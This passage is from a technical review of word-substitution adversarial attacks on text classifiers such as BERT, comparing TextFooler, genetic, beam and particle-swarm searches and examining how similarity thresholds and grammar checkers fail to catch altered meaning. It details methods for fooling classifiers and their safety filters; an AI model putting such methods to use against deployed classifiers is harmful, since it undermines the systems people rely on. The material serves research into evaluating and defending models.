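These results depend on being able to query the target. Jin and colleagues also tested texts that had fooled one classifier on others. Of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, the LSTM labelled 85.1% correctly and the convolutional network 84.1%. SNLI texts transferred better, with two other entailment classifiers labelling 58.2% and 54.6% correctly. Jin and colleagues conclude that texts made against the most accurate model, BERT, transfer best, but their IMDB results don't support this. The convolutional network labelled only 74.9% of the reviews made against the LSTM correctly.

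### How much the ranking contributes

To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of words. BERT's accuracy then fell only to 68.3% on MR, 80.8% on AG News and 59.2% on SNLI. The success rate on MR was about 21%, compared with 87% for the full attack.

However, the random version had to stop at the same share of changed words as the full attack. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking finds influential words early, but not how well a random order would do if it could continue. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, let it continue until it had tried every word. Against BERT on MR, with candidates from WordNet, TextFooler's ranking mainly reduced the share of words changed. It succeeded on 54.0% of texts, compared with 53.4% for random order. On texts that every search method had attacked successfully, the ranking changed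 14.6% of the words, compared with 17.3% for random order.

It made a larger difference on Yelp reviews with candidates from HowNet, where it raised the success rate from 72.3% to 91.9%. This is probably because the similarity test compares the whole text with the original, so changes to unimportant words use up the permitted difference before the attack reaches the important ones.

Some attacks rank words by replacing each one with an "unknown" marker instead of deleting it, which worked about equally well in the comparison by Yoo and colleagues. An attacker with white-box access can use the size of the gradient at each word. PWWS multiplies the effect of hiding a word by the damage that its best replacement does. This takes more queries, because the attack has to test every candidate before it starts, but unlike deletion it accounts for the possibility that an important word has no harmful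 replacement. On MR with HowNet candidates, attacks succeeded on 73.6% of texts with the PWWS ranking and 53.6% with deletion.

### Genetic search

The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* keeps 60 versions of the text at once and breeds new ones from the most promising. It relies on a subroutine called Perturb, which changes one word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours.
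2. Take its eight nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors and drop any beyond a maximum distance.
3. Use a language model to keep the four that fit the surrounding words best.
4. Insert the one that most raises the score of the label the attacker wants.

The attack creates the first generation by calling Perturb 60 times on the original text. If the classifier gives the best version the wanted label, the attack stops. Otherwise, that version passes unchanged into the next generation, and the attack creates 59 children to fill the rest. For each child, it draws two parents, with higher-scoring versions more likely to be chosen, and takes each word at random from one parent or the other. It then applies Perturb to the child. The attack fails if it hasn't succeeded after 20 generations, or if it would have to change more than 20% of the words on IMDB or 25% on SNLI.

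In the invented example, the parents "a shrewd film with superb acting" and "a clever film with terrific acting" could produce "a shrewd film with terrific acting". Combining parents lets the attack join changes it found separately, and keeping many versions prevents one poor early choice from deciding the outcome. However, with four candidates per call, each generation can take about 240 queries.

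The attack succeeded on 97% of the IMDB reviews and changed 14.7% of their words on average. Applying Perturb greedily to a single version of each review succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words. This is evidence for keeping a population of versions, but the baseline is weak because Perturb picks words at random, while a greedy search normally ranks them.

In one published example, an attack changes a review's complaint about "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" to "horrific acting, horrific plot, and horrifying choice of actors". Together with two other word swaps, this moved an LSTM from 78% confidence in negative to 60% in positive, although the new wording is, if anything, more negative.

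### Beam search and particle swarms

Beam search keeps the best $b$ versions of the text after each round and tries every allowed replacement of every unchanged word in each. With $b = 1$ it is plain greedy search, which differs from TextFooler in reconsidering all the remaining words after each change. For 20 words with ten candidates each, TextFooler needs at most about 220 queries. Plain greedy search needs 200 in the first round, 190 in the second and up to 2,100 in total, and a beam of eight can need about eight times as many. The maximum number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text for TextFooler and with the square of the length for the other two.

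Particle swarm optimisation, which Zang and colleagues combined with their sememe candidates, also keeps 60 versions of the text, called particles. It records each particle's best version so far and the best version found by the whole swarm. Particles change by copying words from these two versions, mostly from their own best early in the search and from the swarm's best later. Random replacements add variety, but they become less likely as more words differ from the original and stop when half do.

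A number called the velocity controls the copying at each word position $d$:

$$v_d \leftarrow \omega v_d + (1 - \omega)\left[\mathcal{I}(p_d, x_d) + \mathcal{I}(g_d, x_d)\right]$$

Here $x_d$ is the particle's current word, $p_d$ is the word in its own best version and $g_d$ is the word in the swarm's best version. $\mathcal{I}$ is 1 if the two words it compares are the same and −1 if they differ, and $\omega$ sets how much of the old velocity remains. The chance of copying the word is $1/(1 + e^{-v_d})$.

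As printed, the formula makes copying unlikely when it would matter. If the current word differs from both best versions, the velocity moves towards −2 and the chance of copying towards 12%. Reversing the sign of $\mathcal{I}$ moves the chance towards 88% instead, which is presumably what Zang and colleagues intended. Anyone implementing the search from the paper should check the sign against their published code.

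### Comparing searches under equal constraints

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as better than the genetic attack, with success rates of 99.7% against 97.0% on IMDB and 95.8% against 70.0% on SNLI. The genetic attack's figures are identical to those in its own paper, where much besides the search was different:

- **Candidates.** The genetic attack considered eight neighbours per word and TextFooler 50. Its maximum distance of 0.5 was also stricter. For vectors of length 1 it corresponds to a minimum cosine of 0.875, or 0.75 if the 0.5 refers to the squared distance. TextFooler's minimum is 0.7 according to Jin and colleagues and 0.5 according to Morris and colleagues.
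- **Filters.** The genetic attack used a language model and capped the share of changed words, while TextFooler used a sentence encoder.
- **Goal.** On SNLI, the genetic attack had to turn entailment into contradiction or the reverse. TextFooler could also succeed by getting the answer "neutral".
- **Target.** The SNLI classifiers had different designs, and the genetic attack's IMDB experiments limited reviews to 100 words.

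Two sets of experiments with the TextAttack library show the effect of such differences. In the paper that introduced the library, Morris and colleagues ran each attack with its own constraints against BERT on MR. TextFooler succeeded on 88.7% of texts, and a faster variant of the genetic attack, with a somewhat stricter language-model test, succeeded on 40.7%. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, first TextFooler's and then those of a stricter version called TFAdjusted.

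| Constraints | Greedy search: success | Greedy search: queries | Genetic search: success | Genetic search: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 91.1% | 77 | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted | 10.6% | 27 | 12.0% | 4,432 |

Under TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeds more often than TextFooler's own search but uses about 42 times as many queries. The advantage first credited to TextFooler's search therefore came from looser constraints. Changing the constraints moves the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with at most 3.9 for changing the search. The 1.4-point gap between the searches under TFAdjusted could be due to chance in a sample of 1,000 texts.

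These papers also report different success rates for TextFooler on MR (86.6%, 88.7% and 91.1%) and different query counts (from 77 to 166). Small differences between numbers from separate papers therefore mean little. Query counts also depend on the software. TextAttack, for instance, stores the classifier's outputs to avoid querying it twice on the same text, and this alone made the genetic attack five times faster.

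Yoo and colleagues extended the comparison to more searches. They fixed three combinations of candidate source and constraints, set all similarity thresholds to 0.9 and ran every search with each combination. The table shows some of their results against BERT. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search | MR, word vectors | MR, HowNet | MR, WordNet | Yelp, WordNet |
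|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 17.6% / 12 | 48.8% / 49 | 53.4% / 24 | 53.9% / 118 |
| Ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 17.0% / 29 | 53.6% / 59 | 54.0% / 40 | 54.3% / 238 |
| Plain greedy | 20.6% / 35 | 78.6% / 214 | 59.4% / 69 | 63.2% / 1,480 |
| Beam of eight | 21.8% / 175 | 81.2% / 632 | 65.8% / 303 | 67.3% / 9,674 |
| Genetic | 21.8% / 516 | 80.0% / 1,670 | 65.6% / 1,063 | 62.1% / 8,257 |
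| Particle swarm | 21.8% / 2,413 | 82.4% / 2,039 | 65.4% / 2,078 | 74.9% / 28,971 |

Yoo and colleagues call the effect of the search "modest". With word vectors that is fair, since on MR no search gets past 21.8%. With HowNet it is an understatement, because merely reconsidering every word after each change raises the success rate from 53.6% to 78.6%. Zang and colleagues also found a large effect with HowNet candidates. On SST-2, their greedy search succeeded against BERT on 74.8% of texts and their swarm on 91.2%. (Their table can't show how genetic search does with these candidates, because all six figures in that row repeat the row for word vectors with swarm search, apparently by mistake.)

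The genetic algorithm beat a beam search of width eight in only one of 15 settings and used more queries in 11. Yoo and colleagues had to repair both population-based searches before comparing them, because the original programs combined versions of a text without checking that the result still met the constraints. The programs could therefore return texts that a greedy search would have had to reject. Yoo and colleagues also criticise Huangzhao Zhang and colleagues for declaring a sampling method superior to the genetic attack in 2019 without applying any constraint on meaning.

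### Text length, query budget and the quality of the result

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, where it takes little computation. On SNLI, ranking can even waste queries. With word vectors, plain greedy search needed 7 queries per successful attack on BERT, while ranking by deletion needed 22 and succeeded slightly less often. Ranking by deletion takes one query per word, and an average premise and hypothesis together have about 22 words, so nearly all of those queries probably went to ranking.

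For texts longer than a few sentences, or when an attacker can send only a few queries, they recommend a ranked search like TextFooler's. If queries are unlimited, particle swarm search succeeds most often. Averaged over nearly all the settings, though, its success rate was only 1.2 percentage points higher than that of beam search with a width of eight, and it used 6.3 times as many queries.

The most successful search doesn't necessarily produce the best text. On MR texts that every method attacked successfully, with WordNet candidates, the beam of eight changed 10.1% of the words and the swarm changed 16.1%. Perplexity roughly doubled with the beam and nearly tripled with the swarm. A beam adds one change per round and stops at the first success, so it tends to change few words. Particles in the swarm take words from one another and from random replacements, and the search has no step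 that removes unnecessary changes.

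## Setting similarity thresholds, and what they fail to catch

An attack's search can only choose versions of a text that pass its constraints, and the constraints on meaning are mostly minimum similarity scores. Stricter minimums, together with a grammar check, cut TextFooler's success rate on MR from 86.6% to 10.6%. The remaining adversarial texts were closer in meaning to the originals, but many of the changes only replaced a word with another form of it, such as "film" with "films".

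### The word filter and the sentence filter

The word filter requires a minimum cosine similarity between the counter-fitted vectors of the old word and its replacement. Each word has only one vector, so a pair of words gets the same score in every sentence. The sentence filter requires a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors that a sentence encoder, usually the Universal Sentence Encoder, produces for the text before and after the replacement.

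Replacing one word hardly changes the vector of a long text. Many attacks therefore encode only a window around the changed word $i$, from word $i-w$ to word $i+w$. Chiang and Lee give $w = 7$ for TextFooler and BAE, a window of 15 words. One word is less than half a per cent of an average IMDB review but almost 7% of this window. But an encoder trained on complete texts then has to score fragments, so *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* encodes the whole text.

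The conversion between a minimum cosine and a maximum distance comes from multiplying out the squared distance. If $u$ and $v$ have length 1, then $u \cdot u = v \cdot v = 1$ and $u \cdot v = \cos\theta$, so

$$\|u - v\|^2 = u \cdot u - 2\,u \cdot v + v \cdot v = 2 - 2\cos\theta.$$

A minimum cosine of $e$ is therefore the same test as a maximum distance of $\sqrt{2 - 2e}$.

| Minimum cosine | Maximum distance | Largest angle |
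|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 60° |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 46° |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 41° |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 26° |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 11° |

### Which thresholds TextFooler used

Jin and colleagues state a minimum word similarity of 0.7 for TextFooler, but Morris and colleagues say that the attack used 0.5. According to a comment in TextAttack's reimplementation, the code that the TextFooler team released, along with some test results, indicated 0.5. Somebody who built the attack from the paper alone would get a stricter filter than the one used for the published results.

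The paper gives no value for the sentence threshold, and later sources give 0.5, 0.841 and 0.878, which all appear to describe the same filter. According to the comment in TextAttack, the original program used the angle $\theta$ between the two sentence vectors but left out a division by $\pi$. It therefore required $1 - \theta \ge 0.5$, which allows an angle of up to half a radian, or about 29°. The cosine of half a radian is 0.878, the figure Chiang and Lee list. TextAttack restores the division and gets $1 - 0.5/\pi = 0.841$.

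Omitting the division by $\pi$ made the filter much stricter. With the division and the same threshold of 0.5, the program would have accepted any text whose vector was within 90° of the original's (a cosine of 0 or more).

BAE seems to have inherited the formula from TextFooler. TextAttack quotes an email in which BAE's author says the attack kept most of TextFooler's specifications. The BAE paper gives a minimum cosine of 0.8, while Chiang and Lee list 0.936, which equals $1 - 0.2/\pi$. If 0.936 is a corrected angle score and not a cosine, the equivalent cosine is 0.980.

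Two other settings weaken the sentence filter in TextAttack's version of TextFooler. One skips the test when a text is shorter than the 15-word window, so "A grating, emaciated flick", a four-word MR review, can become "A grates, lanky flick" without a sentence-level check. The original program may also have skipped short texts. Jin and colleagues report an average similarity of only 0.45 between original and changed SNLI texts, which is below the threshold whether the score is a cosine or $1 - \theta$. Switching the filter off lowered the average only to 0.44. They attribute this to the encoder being less sensitive on short texts, but if the filter had applied to every SNLI text, the average should have been higher.

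The other setting follows the paper's pseudocode and compares each new version with the latest one, so small changes can add up. In the worst case, which the filter does not prevent, three replacements in the same window could each turn the vector by half a radian in the same direction, reducing its cosine similarity to the original to 0.07. Chiang and Lee list TextFooler as comparing each new version with the original, so published descriptions of the attack differ on this too.

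The next table gives the thresholds Chiang and Lee list for seven attacks. A2T is a 2021 attack by Yoo and Qi, and TFAdjusted is the stricter version of TextFooler.

| Attack | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Text encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 0.75 (a squared distance of 0.5) | none | – |
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | 15-word window |
| BERT-Attack | none | 0.7 or lower, depending on the dataset | whole text |
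| BAE | none | 0.936 | 15-word window |
| CLARE | none | 0.7 | 15-word window |
| A2T | 0.8 | 0.9, with a different encoder | 15-word window |
| TFAdjusted | 0.9 | 0.98 | 15-word window |

A minimum similarity of 0.7 is much less strict when applied to a whole IMDB review than to 15 words, so the thresholds in the sentence column can't be used to rank the attacks by strictness.

### Tuning the thresholds to human ratings

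Morris and colleagues set the thresholds for TFAdjusted by asking crowdworkers. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They chose 0.9 as the minimum cosine similarity between words, based on the average answers at each level of similarity.

With that minimum in place, they ran the attack at sentence thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. For each threshold, ten people rated each of 100 changed texts from 1 to 5 on whether the changes preserved the meaning. They wanted an average rating of at least 4 ("agree"), and the 0.98 threshold achieved this. TFAdjusted combines the earlier minimum and the 0.98 sentence threshold with TextFooler's search and a grammar checker.

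It isn't clear which encoder the 0.98 threshold applies to. The paper's appendix describes a BERT encoder trained on entailment data and then on sentence pairs rated for similarity. In the notes published with their code, however, Morris and colleagues name the Universal Sentence Encoder. Chiang and Lee name it too. The appendix is more detailed, so it is more likely to be right, but anyone reusing the threshold should check the code. Encoders spread their scores differently, so 0.98 may be strict with one and lenient with another.

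The table below compares TextFooler (before) with TFAdjusted (after) in attacks on BERT classifiers. Morris and colleagues did not collect meaning ratings for the entailment datasets.

| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
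| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

A classifier with 86.0% accuracy on MR would still be about 77% accurate under TFAdjusted, compared with 11.5% under TextFooler. People also found it harder to tell that TFAdjusted's texts had been altered. The average rating for preserving meaning on Yelp is still slightly below 4, and even with an average of 4, some individual texts could have changed in meaning.

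The "before" success rates for the three review datasets match those calculated from Jin and colleagues' results, so they probably come from the original program, while the "after" rates come from TextAttack. The difference in programs doesn't explain the drop, because on MR the drop was slightly larger when Morris and colleagues ran both sets of constraints in TextAttack.

"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" prints ten randomly chosen MR texts with the output of both attacks. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. Most of the successes lost under TFAdjusted were not valid adversarial examples. TextFooler had changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and "powerful enough" to "pompous enough". In each case the classifier may have been right to change its answer. But TFAdjusted's stricter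 constraints also blocked "presentable" as a replacement for "passable" in "this could be a passable date film", which many readers would accept. Its success rate is therefore low partly because it blocks usable changes.

### Which constraint lowers the success rate

Morris and colleagues then removed one constraint at a time from TFAdjusted and measured how often the attack succeeded.

| Constraint removed | MR | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI | MultiNLI |
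|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| word similarity | 52.9% | 87.1% | 74.6% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| sentence similarity | 28.7% | 45.0% | 22.9% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| grammar check | 11.6% | 15.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

(The MultiNLI figure with all constraints is 14.3% here and 14.8% in their main results.)

The word threshold matters most on every dataset. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, even though every change still had to reach a sentence similarity of 0.98. TextFooler, with a much looser sentence threshold, succeeded on 85.0%. On long reviews, then, a seemingly very strict sentence threshold hardly limits the attack.

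However, nobody rated the texts from these reduced attacks, so the experiment measures how much each constraint restricts the attack but not how well it protects meaning. Banning nine in ten candidates at random would also lower the success rate. Finding out whether the word threshold removes the right candidates requires a different kind of test.

Stricter constraints also produce far fewer adversarial examples for retraining a classifier. From the 9,595 sentences in the MR training set, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted 825. Morris and colleagues added each set to the training data and retrained BERT with five random seeds. The TextFooler examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences, and the TFAdjusted examples slightly raised it. Neither set made the classifier significantly harder to attack. Jin and colleagues had reported that retraining raised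 BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 18.7%. But Morris and colleagues found that robustness varied a lot between training runs, and they suspect that the earlier gain came from a single lucky run.

### High word similarity favours other forms of the same word

Chiang and Lee tested whether word similarity distinguishes good replacements from bad ones. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in AG News articles, they collected synonyms for the sense used in the article, synonyms for its other senses, antonyms, other forms of the word and random words. They calculated the cosine similarity of each to the original word in the counter-fitted vectors, then measured how well a threshold could separate the first group from each of the others.

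Chiang and Lee's measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. At any threshold, precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that are accepted. Lowering the threshold traces the curve, and the area under it is 1 if every right-sense synonym scores higher than every other word in the comparison. They give 0.5 as the result of guessing, which is correct if half the words are right-sense synonyms.

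| Group to separate from right-sense synonyms | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| other forms of the same word | 0.433 |
| synonyms in a wrong sense | 0.627 |
| random common words | 0.900 |
| random rare words | 0.919 |
| antonyms | 0.980 |

The result for wrong-sense synonyms is poor because each word has only one vector, so "urge" has the same similarity score to "recommend" in every sentence. A threshold that rejects "urge" as a replacement in "I highly recommend it" also rejects it in a sentence about a travel agent's advice, where it would be a good replacement.

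The excellent result for antonyms overstates how well the filter works. Chiang and Lee took their antonyms from WordNet, which was also one of the sources of the antonym pairs that counter-fitting pushed apart, so the test largely checks whether the vectors reflect the list used to adjust them. The test also has no group for related words that are neither synonyms nor antonyms, such as "Singapore" and "Malaysia". These are much harder to filter out than random words, and they account for some of TextFooler's worst factual errors.

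The 0.433 for other forms of the same word explains the effect of raising the threshold. "Recommends" tends to score closer to "recommend" than a true synonym such as "commend" does, so a high minimum removes the synonyms first and keeps the inflected forms. Chiang and Lee noticed this when they read TFAdjusted's output on AG News. In the two examples they print, every replacement except "wares" for "goods" is another form of the original word. Many of these changes are ungrammatical, and the grammar checker misses a lot of them.

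Morris and colleagues introduce TFAdjusted with an example of the same type. The attack changed "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "Skip the films and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's label flipped. (The labels in the figure change from negative to positive, but the caption gives the reverse.) Most readers would still take the sentence as advice to avoid the film, so the label should not change, and the example is a fair test of sentiment classification. But it shows that BERT is sensitive to a plural ending, which is a narrower finding than sensitivity to synonyms. In an entailment task, making a noun plural could change the correct label, since a premise about one dog running does not entail that dogs are running.

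### Sentence encoders score antonyms like synonyms

A sentence encoder processes the words around the change, so it could in principle compensate for the word filter, which ignores context. Chiang and Lee tested this on the same AG News articles. They took the positions where TextFooler had replaced words and filled one to ten of them with replacements of a single type, such as antonyms or right-sense synonyms. They then compared each result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder and a 15-word window.

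Similarity fell as the number of replaced words rose, but the type of replacement made little difference. Texts with antonyms scored about as high as texts with synonyms, and right-sense synonyms scored no higher than wrong-sense ones. Even replacing up to ten words with random common words left the average similarity at roughly 0.80 or above. Other forms of the same word scored highest, as they had with the word filter. For a given number of replacements, the score ranges for different types overlapped so much that no threshold could separate good changes from bad. Other encoders gave similar results, and encoding the whole text gave even higher scores.

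A result from Jin and colleagues suggests the same problem with their similarity score. Across their datasets and classifiers, the average score followed the average share of changed words so closely that a straight line accounted for 94% of the variation on classification tasks and 97% on entailment tasks. They concluded that both were useful measures of how much a text had changed. But a score that can be predicted this well from the share of changed words adds little information about whether those changes preserved the meaning.

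Similarity thresholds probably miss some changes in meaning because an attack produces pairs of sentences that share nearly every word, and most encoders were not trained to tell such pairs apart. Encoders can rank pairs that differ in many ways. Morris and colleagues report that the Universal Sentence Encoder's scores correlate at 0.78 with human ratings on a standard benchmark of sentence similarity, and those of a BERT encoder at 0.87.

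### Second-order adversarial examples

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, by John Morris, argues that when an attack succeeds by changing the meaning, the fault lies with the model that filters for similarity. In one example, the premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and the hypothesis changes from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The entailment classifier correctly switches from entailment to contradiction, with 99.9% confidence. But the encoder used as the filter gives the two hypotheses a similarity of 0.93, so an ordinary attack would count the change as a success.

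Morris calls this a second-order adversarial example, meaning a text that fools the constraint whatever the classifier does. A first-order example is one that the constraint correctly accepts and the classifier gets wrong. To find second-order examples deliberately, he wrote an attack on the similarity model $S$ itself. It replaces words with WordNet antonyms and succeeds when

$$S(x, x_{adv}) \ge \epsilon \quad \text{and at least } \gamma \text{ words differ,}$$

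with $\gamma = 3$ in the main experiments. A language model rejects antonyms that fit the sentence much worse than the original word. For comparison, Morris ran a conventional attack on classifiers that used WordNet synonyms and the same similarity model as its constraint.

He repeated both attacks at many values of $\epsilon$ and plotted the success rate of the synonym attack against that of the antonym attack. Under a good constraint, the synonym attack's success rate rises well before the antonym attack's. He scored each curve by dividing the area under it by the product of the two maximum success rates, so a higher score means a better constraint. For instance, an area of 0.105 with maximums of 0.7 and 0.3 gives a score of $0.105 / 0.21 = 0.5$.

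Morris compared the Universal Sentence Encoder with BERTScore, which matches the individual words of two texts using vectors that depend on each word's context. The encoder scored higher in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. With BERT as the classifier, it scored 0.730 against 0.590 on SNLI and 0.423 against 0.290 on SST-2, but the two were nearly equal on MR, at 0.383 and 0.382. Morris calls the encoder effective in the abstract but concedes in the discussion that neither model scored especially high.

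A second experiment gave a different ranking. For each model, Morris measured the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test pairs | Universal Sentence Encoder | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| questions from the website Quora | 0.827 | 0.764 |
| PAWS, pairs edited to differ in meaning but share most words | 0.608 | 0.662 |
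| SNLI hypotheses with synonyms or antonyms swapped in | 0.635 | 0.710 |

Both models did worse on the pairs that resemble an attack's output, and the encoder lost most of its advantage over guessing. BERTScore did better than the encoder on those two sets, reversing the result of the first experiment. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better when one or two words have changed and the encoder is better when more have. If so, the better filter depends on how many words the attack usually replaces.

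The synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack at any given threshold, and Morris takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples are genuine errors by the classifier. That conclusion is doubtful because the antonym attack had a harder task. It needed three words with suitable antonyms, while the synonym attack could succeed with one replacement. Also, no one checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning, and WordNet often gives synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. The comparison can be used to rank constraints, but estimating what share of an attack's successes are false requires human ratings of the successful texts.

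A second-order example can also leave the label unchanged. In a negative review, Morris's attack changed "may please those who love" certain films to "may displease those who hate" them, and "young science fiction fans" to "old" ones. The two versions had a similarity of 0.92, and the classifier correctly kept its negative label. Such a filter failure is harmless in a sentiment attack, but on SNLI it can easily turn a correct prediction into a reported error.

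### Entailment models and language models as judges of meaning

Unlike cosine similarity, entailment has a direction, so a designer could use an entailment classifier to require that each text entail the other. That would rule out replacing "kid" with "girl". But entailment classifiers are among the models that TextFooler defeats most easily, and one built on BERT may make the same mistakes as a target built on BERT. A large language model could use the whole context to judge whether two texts mean the same, but an attack can find its errors too.

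As with paraphrase attacks, repeated tries make such errors more damaging than the judge's average accuracy suggests. If a judge wrongly accepts only 2% of the versions that change the meaning, and its errors are independent, an attack that tries 50 such versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. A judge therefore needs testing on texts that an attack has selected, as well as on ordinary sentence pairs.

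Chiang and Lee recommend such stress tests for every model used as a constraint, and suggest encoders designed to respond to small differences, such as DiffCSE. Their experiment is easy to repeat with a new similarity model by comparing its scores for versions of the same text with right-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms, antonyms and inflected forms. Related words such as "Singapore" and "Malaysia", which their groups leave out, would be worth adding. Morris's antonym attack can then show how high a similarity score a search can find for text altered with antonyms.

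A similarity model that passes validation still needs a threshold. TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* advises researchers to set it using human evaluation. People should rate examples that the same attack generated on the same dataset, using the same encoder and text window, because a threshold tuned on film reviews may be too loose for the eight-word hypotheses in an inference dataset.

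## Checking grammar and fluency by machine

A text can pass the similarity thresholds and still be broken English. Attacks use up to three automatic checks to prevent this: a part-of-speech filter, a grammar checker and a language model. The following table combines the lists in Chiang and Lee with the settings from Morris and colleagues' TextAttack paper.

| Attack | Part-of-speech filter | Grammar checker | Language model |
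|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | none | none | keeps the best four of eight candidates |
| Genetic attack, faster variant | none | none | limits how much less likely the new word may be than the original |
| PWWS | none | none | none |
| TextFooler | yes, but nouns and verbs may replace each other | none | none |
| TFAdjusted | as TextFooler | LanguageTool, no new errors | none |
| BERT-Attack | none | none | proposes the candidates |
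| BAE | as TextFooler | none | proposes the candidates |
| CLARE | none | none | proposes the candidates, with a minimum probability |
| A2T | yes | none | proposes the candidates in one version |

The entry for BAE's part-of-speech filter comes from the full settings in the TextAttack paper and matches the description in the BAE paper. The TextAttack paper's summary table omits the filter, as do Chiang and Lee.

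### Part-of-speech filters

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. A part-of-speech filter rejects a replacement whose label differs from that of the original word. The filter takes little computation and no queries to the target classifier, so TextFooler applies it before its sentence encoder. Jin and colleagues used the tagger from the library spaCy, and TextAttack also supports those from NLTK and flair.

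Part-of-speech labels can be too coarse to catch grammatical errors. TextAttack's version of BAE uses a "universal" set of labels, in which "know", "knew" and "knowing" are all verbs. A filter with these labels allows "they don't really want to know" to become "they don't really want to knew". Singular and plural nouns also share a label, so "a film" can become "a films".

The exception for nouns and verbs also lets errors through. It would allow TextFooler's replacement of "biking" with "motorcycle" even if the tagger labelled both words correctly. TFAdjusted has the same exception, and its output on AG News includes verb forms in place of nouns, as in "Venezuela Prepares for Chavez Recall Voted", where the original had "Vote", and "turmoil in world oil marketed", where it had "market". Anyone reimplementing one of these attacks can switch the exception off, as A2T does, but this rules out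 some candidate replacements.

### What LanguageTool found

LanguageTool is a free, open-source proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules for English. It also uses statistics to detect unusual word sequences and a language model to detect commonly confused words. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues ran it on each successful adversarial text and its original, then compared the number of errors. The comparison is necessary because unaltered film and restaurant reviews already contain many errors.

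LanguageTool found more errors in the changed text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the genetic attack's. The next table gives TextFooler's results against BERT by dataset. Its numbers of changed words are estimates from Jin and colleagues' averages.

| Dataset | Texts with added errors | Words changed per text (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 61.2% | 21 |
| IMDB | 52.8% | 13 |
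| MR | 28.3% | 3 |
| SNLI | 26.7% | 1 or 2 |
| MultiNLI | 20.1% | 1 or 2 |

Long reviews are more likely to gain an error because the attack changes more of their words, but short texts gain more errors per changed word. The percentage of texts with errors is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the texts and the number of changes.

On IMDB, the genetic attack changed at most about 15 words per review, similar to TextFooler, yet fewer of its outputs had added errors. Its language model may be the reason, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the genetic attack also takes closer neighbours as candidates and targeted an LSTM.

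Some types of error became far more common. Morris and colleagues list seven, counted over 3,115 texts from the two attacks. Five of them are:

| Error | Cases in originals | Cases in changed texts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong verb form after "to" | 2 | 123 | "want to knew" |
| pronoun followed directly by an "-ing" form | 3 | 112 | "we wanting" |
| "a" before a plural | 20 | 294 | "a grates" |
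| wrong verb form after words such as "can't" | 25 | 328 | "can't compares" |
| wrong verb form after "they" and similar words | 7 | 78 | "they does" |

The seven error types together rose from 67 cases to 1,054. People rarely make these errors, so they can reveal that a text was altered even when its meaning is clear. Most are wrong forms of a word that would otherwise fit, as one would expect when word vectors place "know" and "knew" close together and a filter then labels both as verbs.

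The text's format also affects the error count. The MR dataset is in lower case with spaces around the punctuation, and Morris and colleagues note that LanguageTool has difficulty parsing some of its text. Attack programs can also add errors when they split a text into pieces and replace one, as when "aren't" became "aren'too". TextAttack keeps the original text alongside the pieces to avoid this. An evaluator should restore capitals and normal spacing in both the original and the altered text before running a grammar checker.

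### What LanguageTool missed

Morris and colleagues prefer automatic grammar checks to human ones because grammar follows rules. They built LanguageTool into TFAdjusted, which rejects any altered text in which LanguageTool finds new errors. They report that none of TFAdjusted's outputs introduced new errors, but the filter guarantees this result, so an independent check is needed to establish whether the texts are grammatical.

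Chiang and Lee made such a check on LanguageTool itself. They took 1,039 AG News texts in which it reported no errors and changed the verbs by rule:

- A verb in the third person singular lost its ending ("misses" became "miss").
- A past tense became an "-ing" form ("won" became "winning").
- Any other verb form became third person singular ("hire" became "hires").

This altered 4.37 verbs per text on average, and LanguageTool flagged 0.97 errors. If each flag corresponds to one altered verb, LanguageTool caught about 22% of the altered verbs.

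The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the rules don't always produce an error. One of the printed examples changes "set a world record" to "sets a world record", which is correct English on its own. The tagger that identified the verbs can also be wrong. But judging by the other examples, the checker almost certainly misses many errors. It reported nothing wrong with "IBM to hires even more new workers" or with "the computes giant plans to has its biggest headcount".

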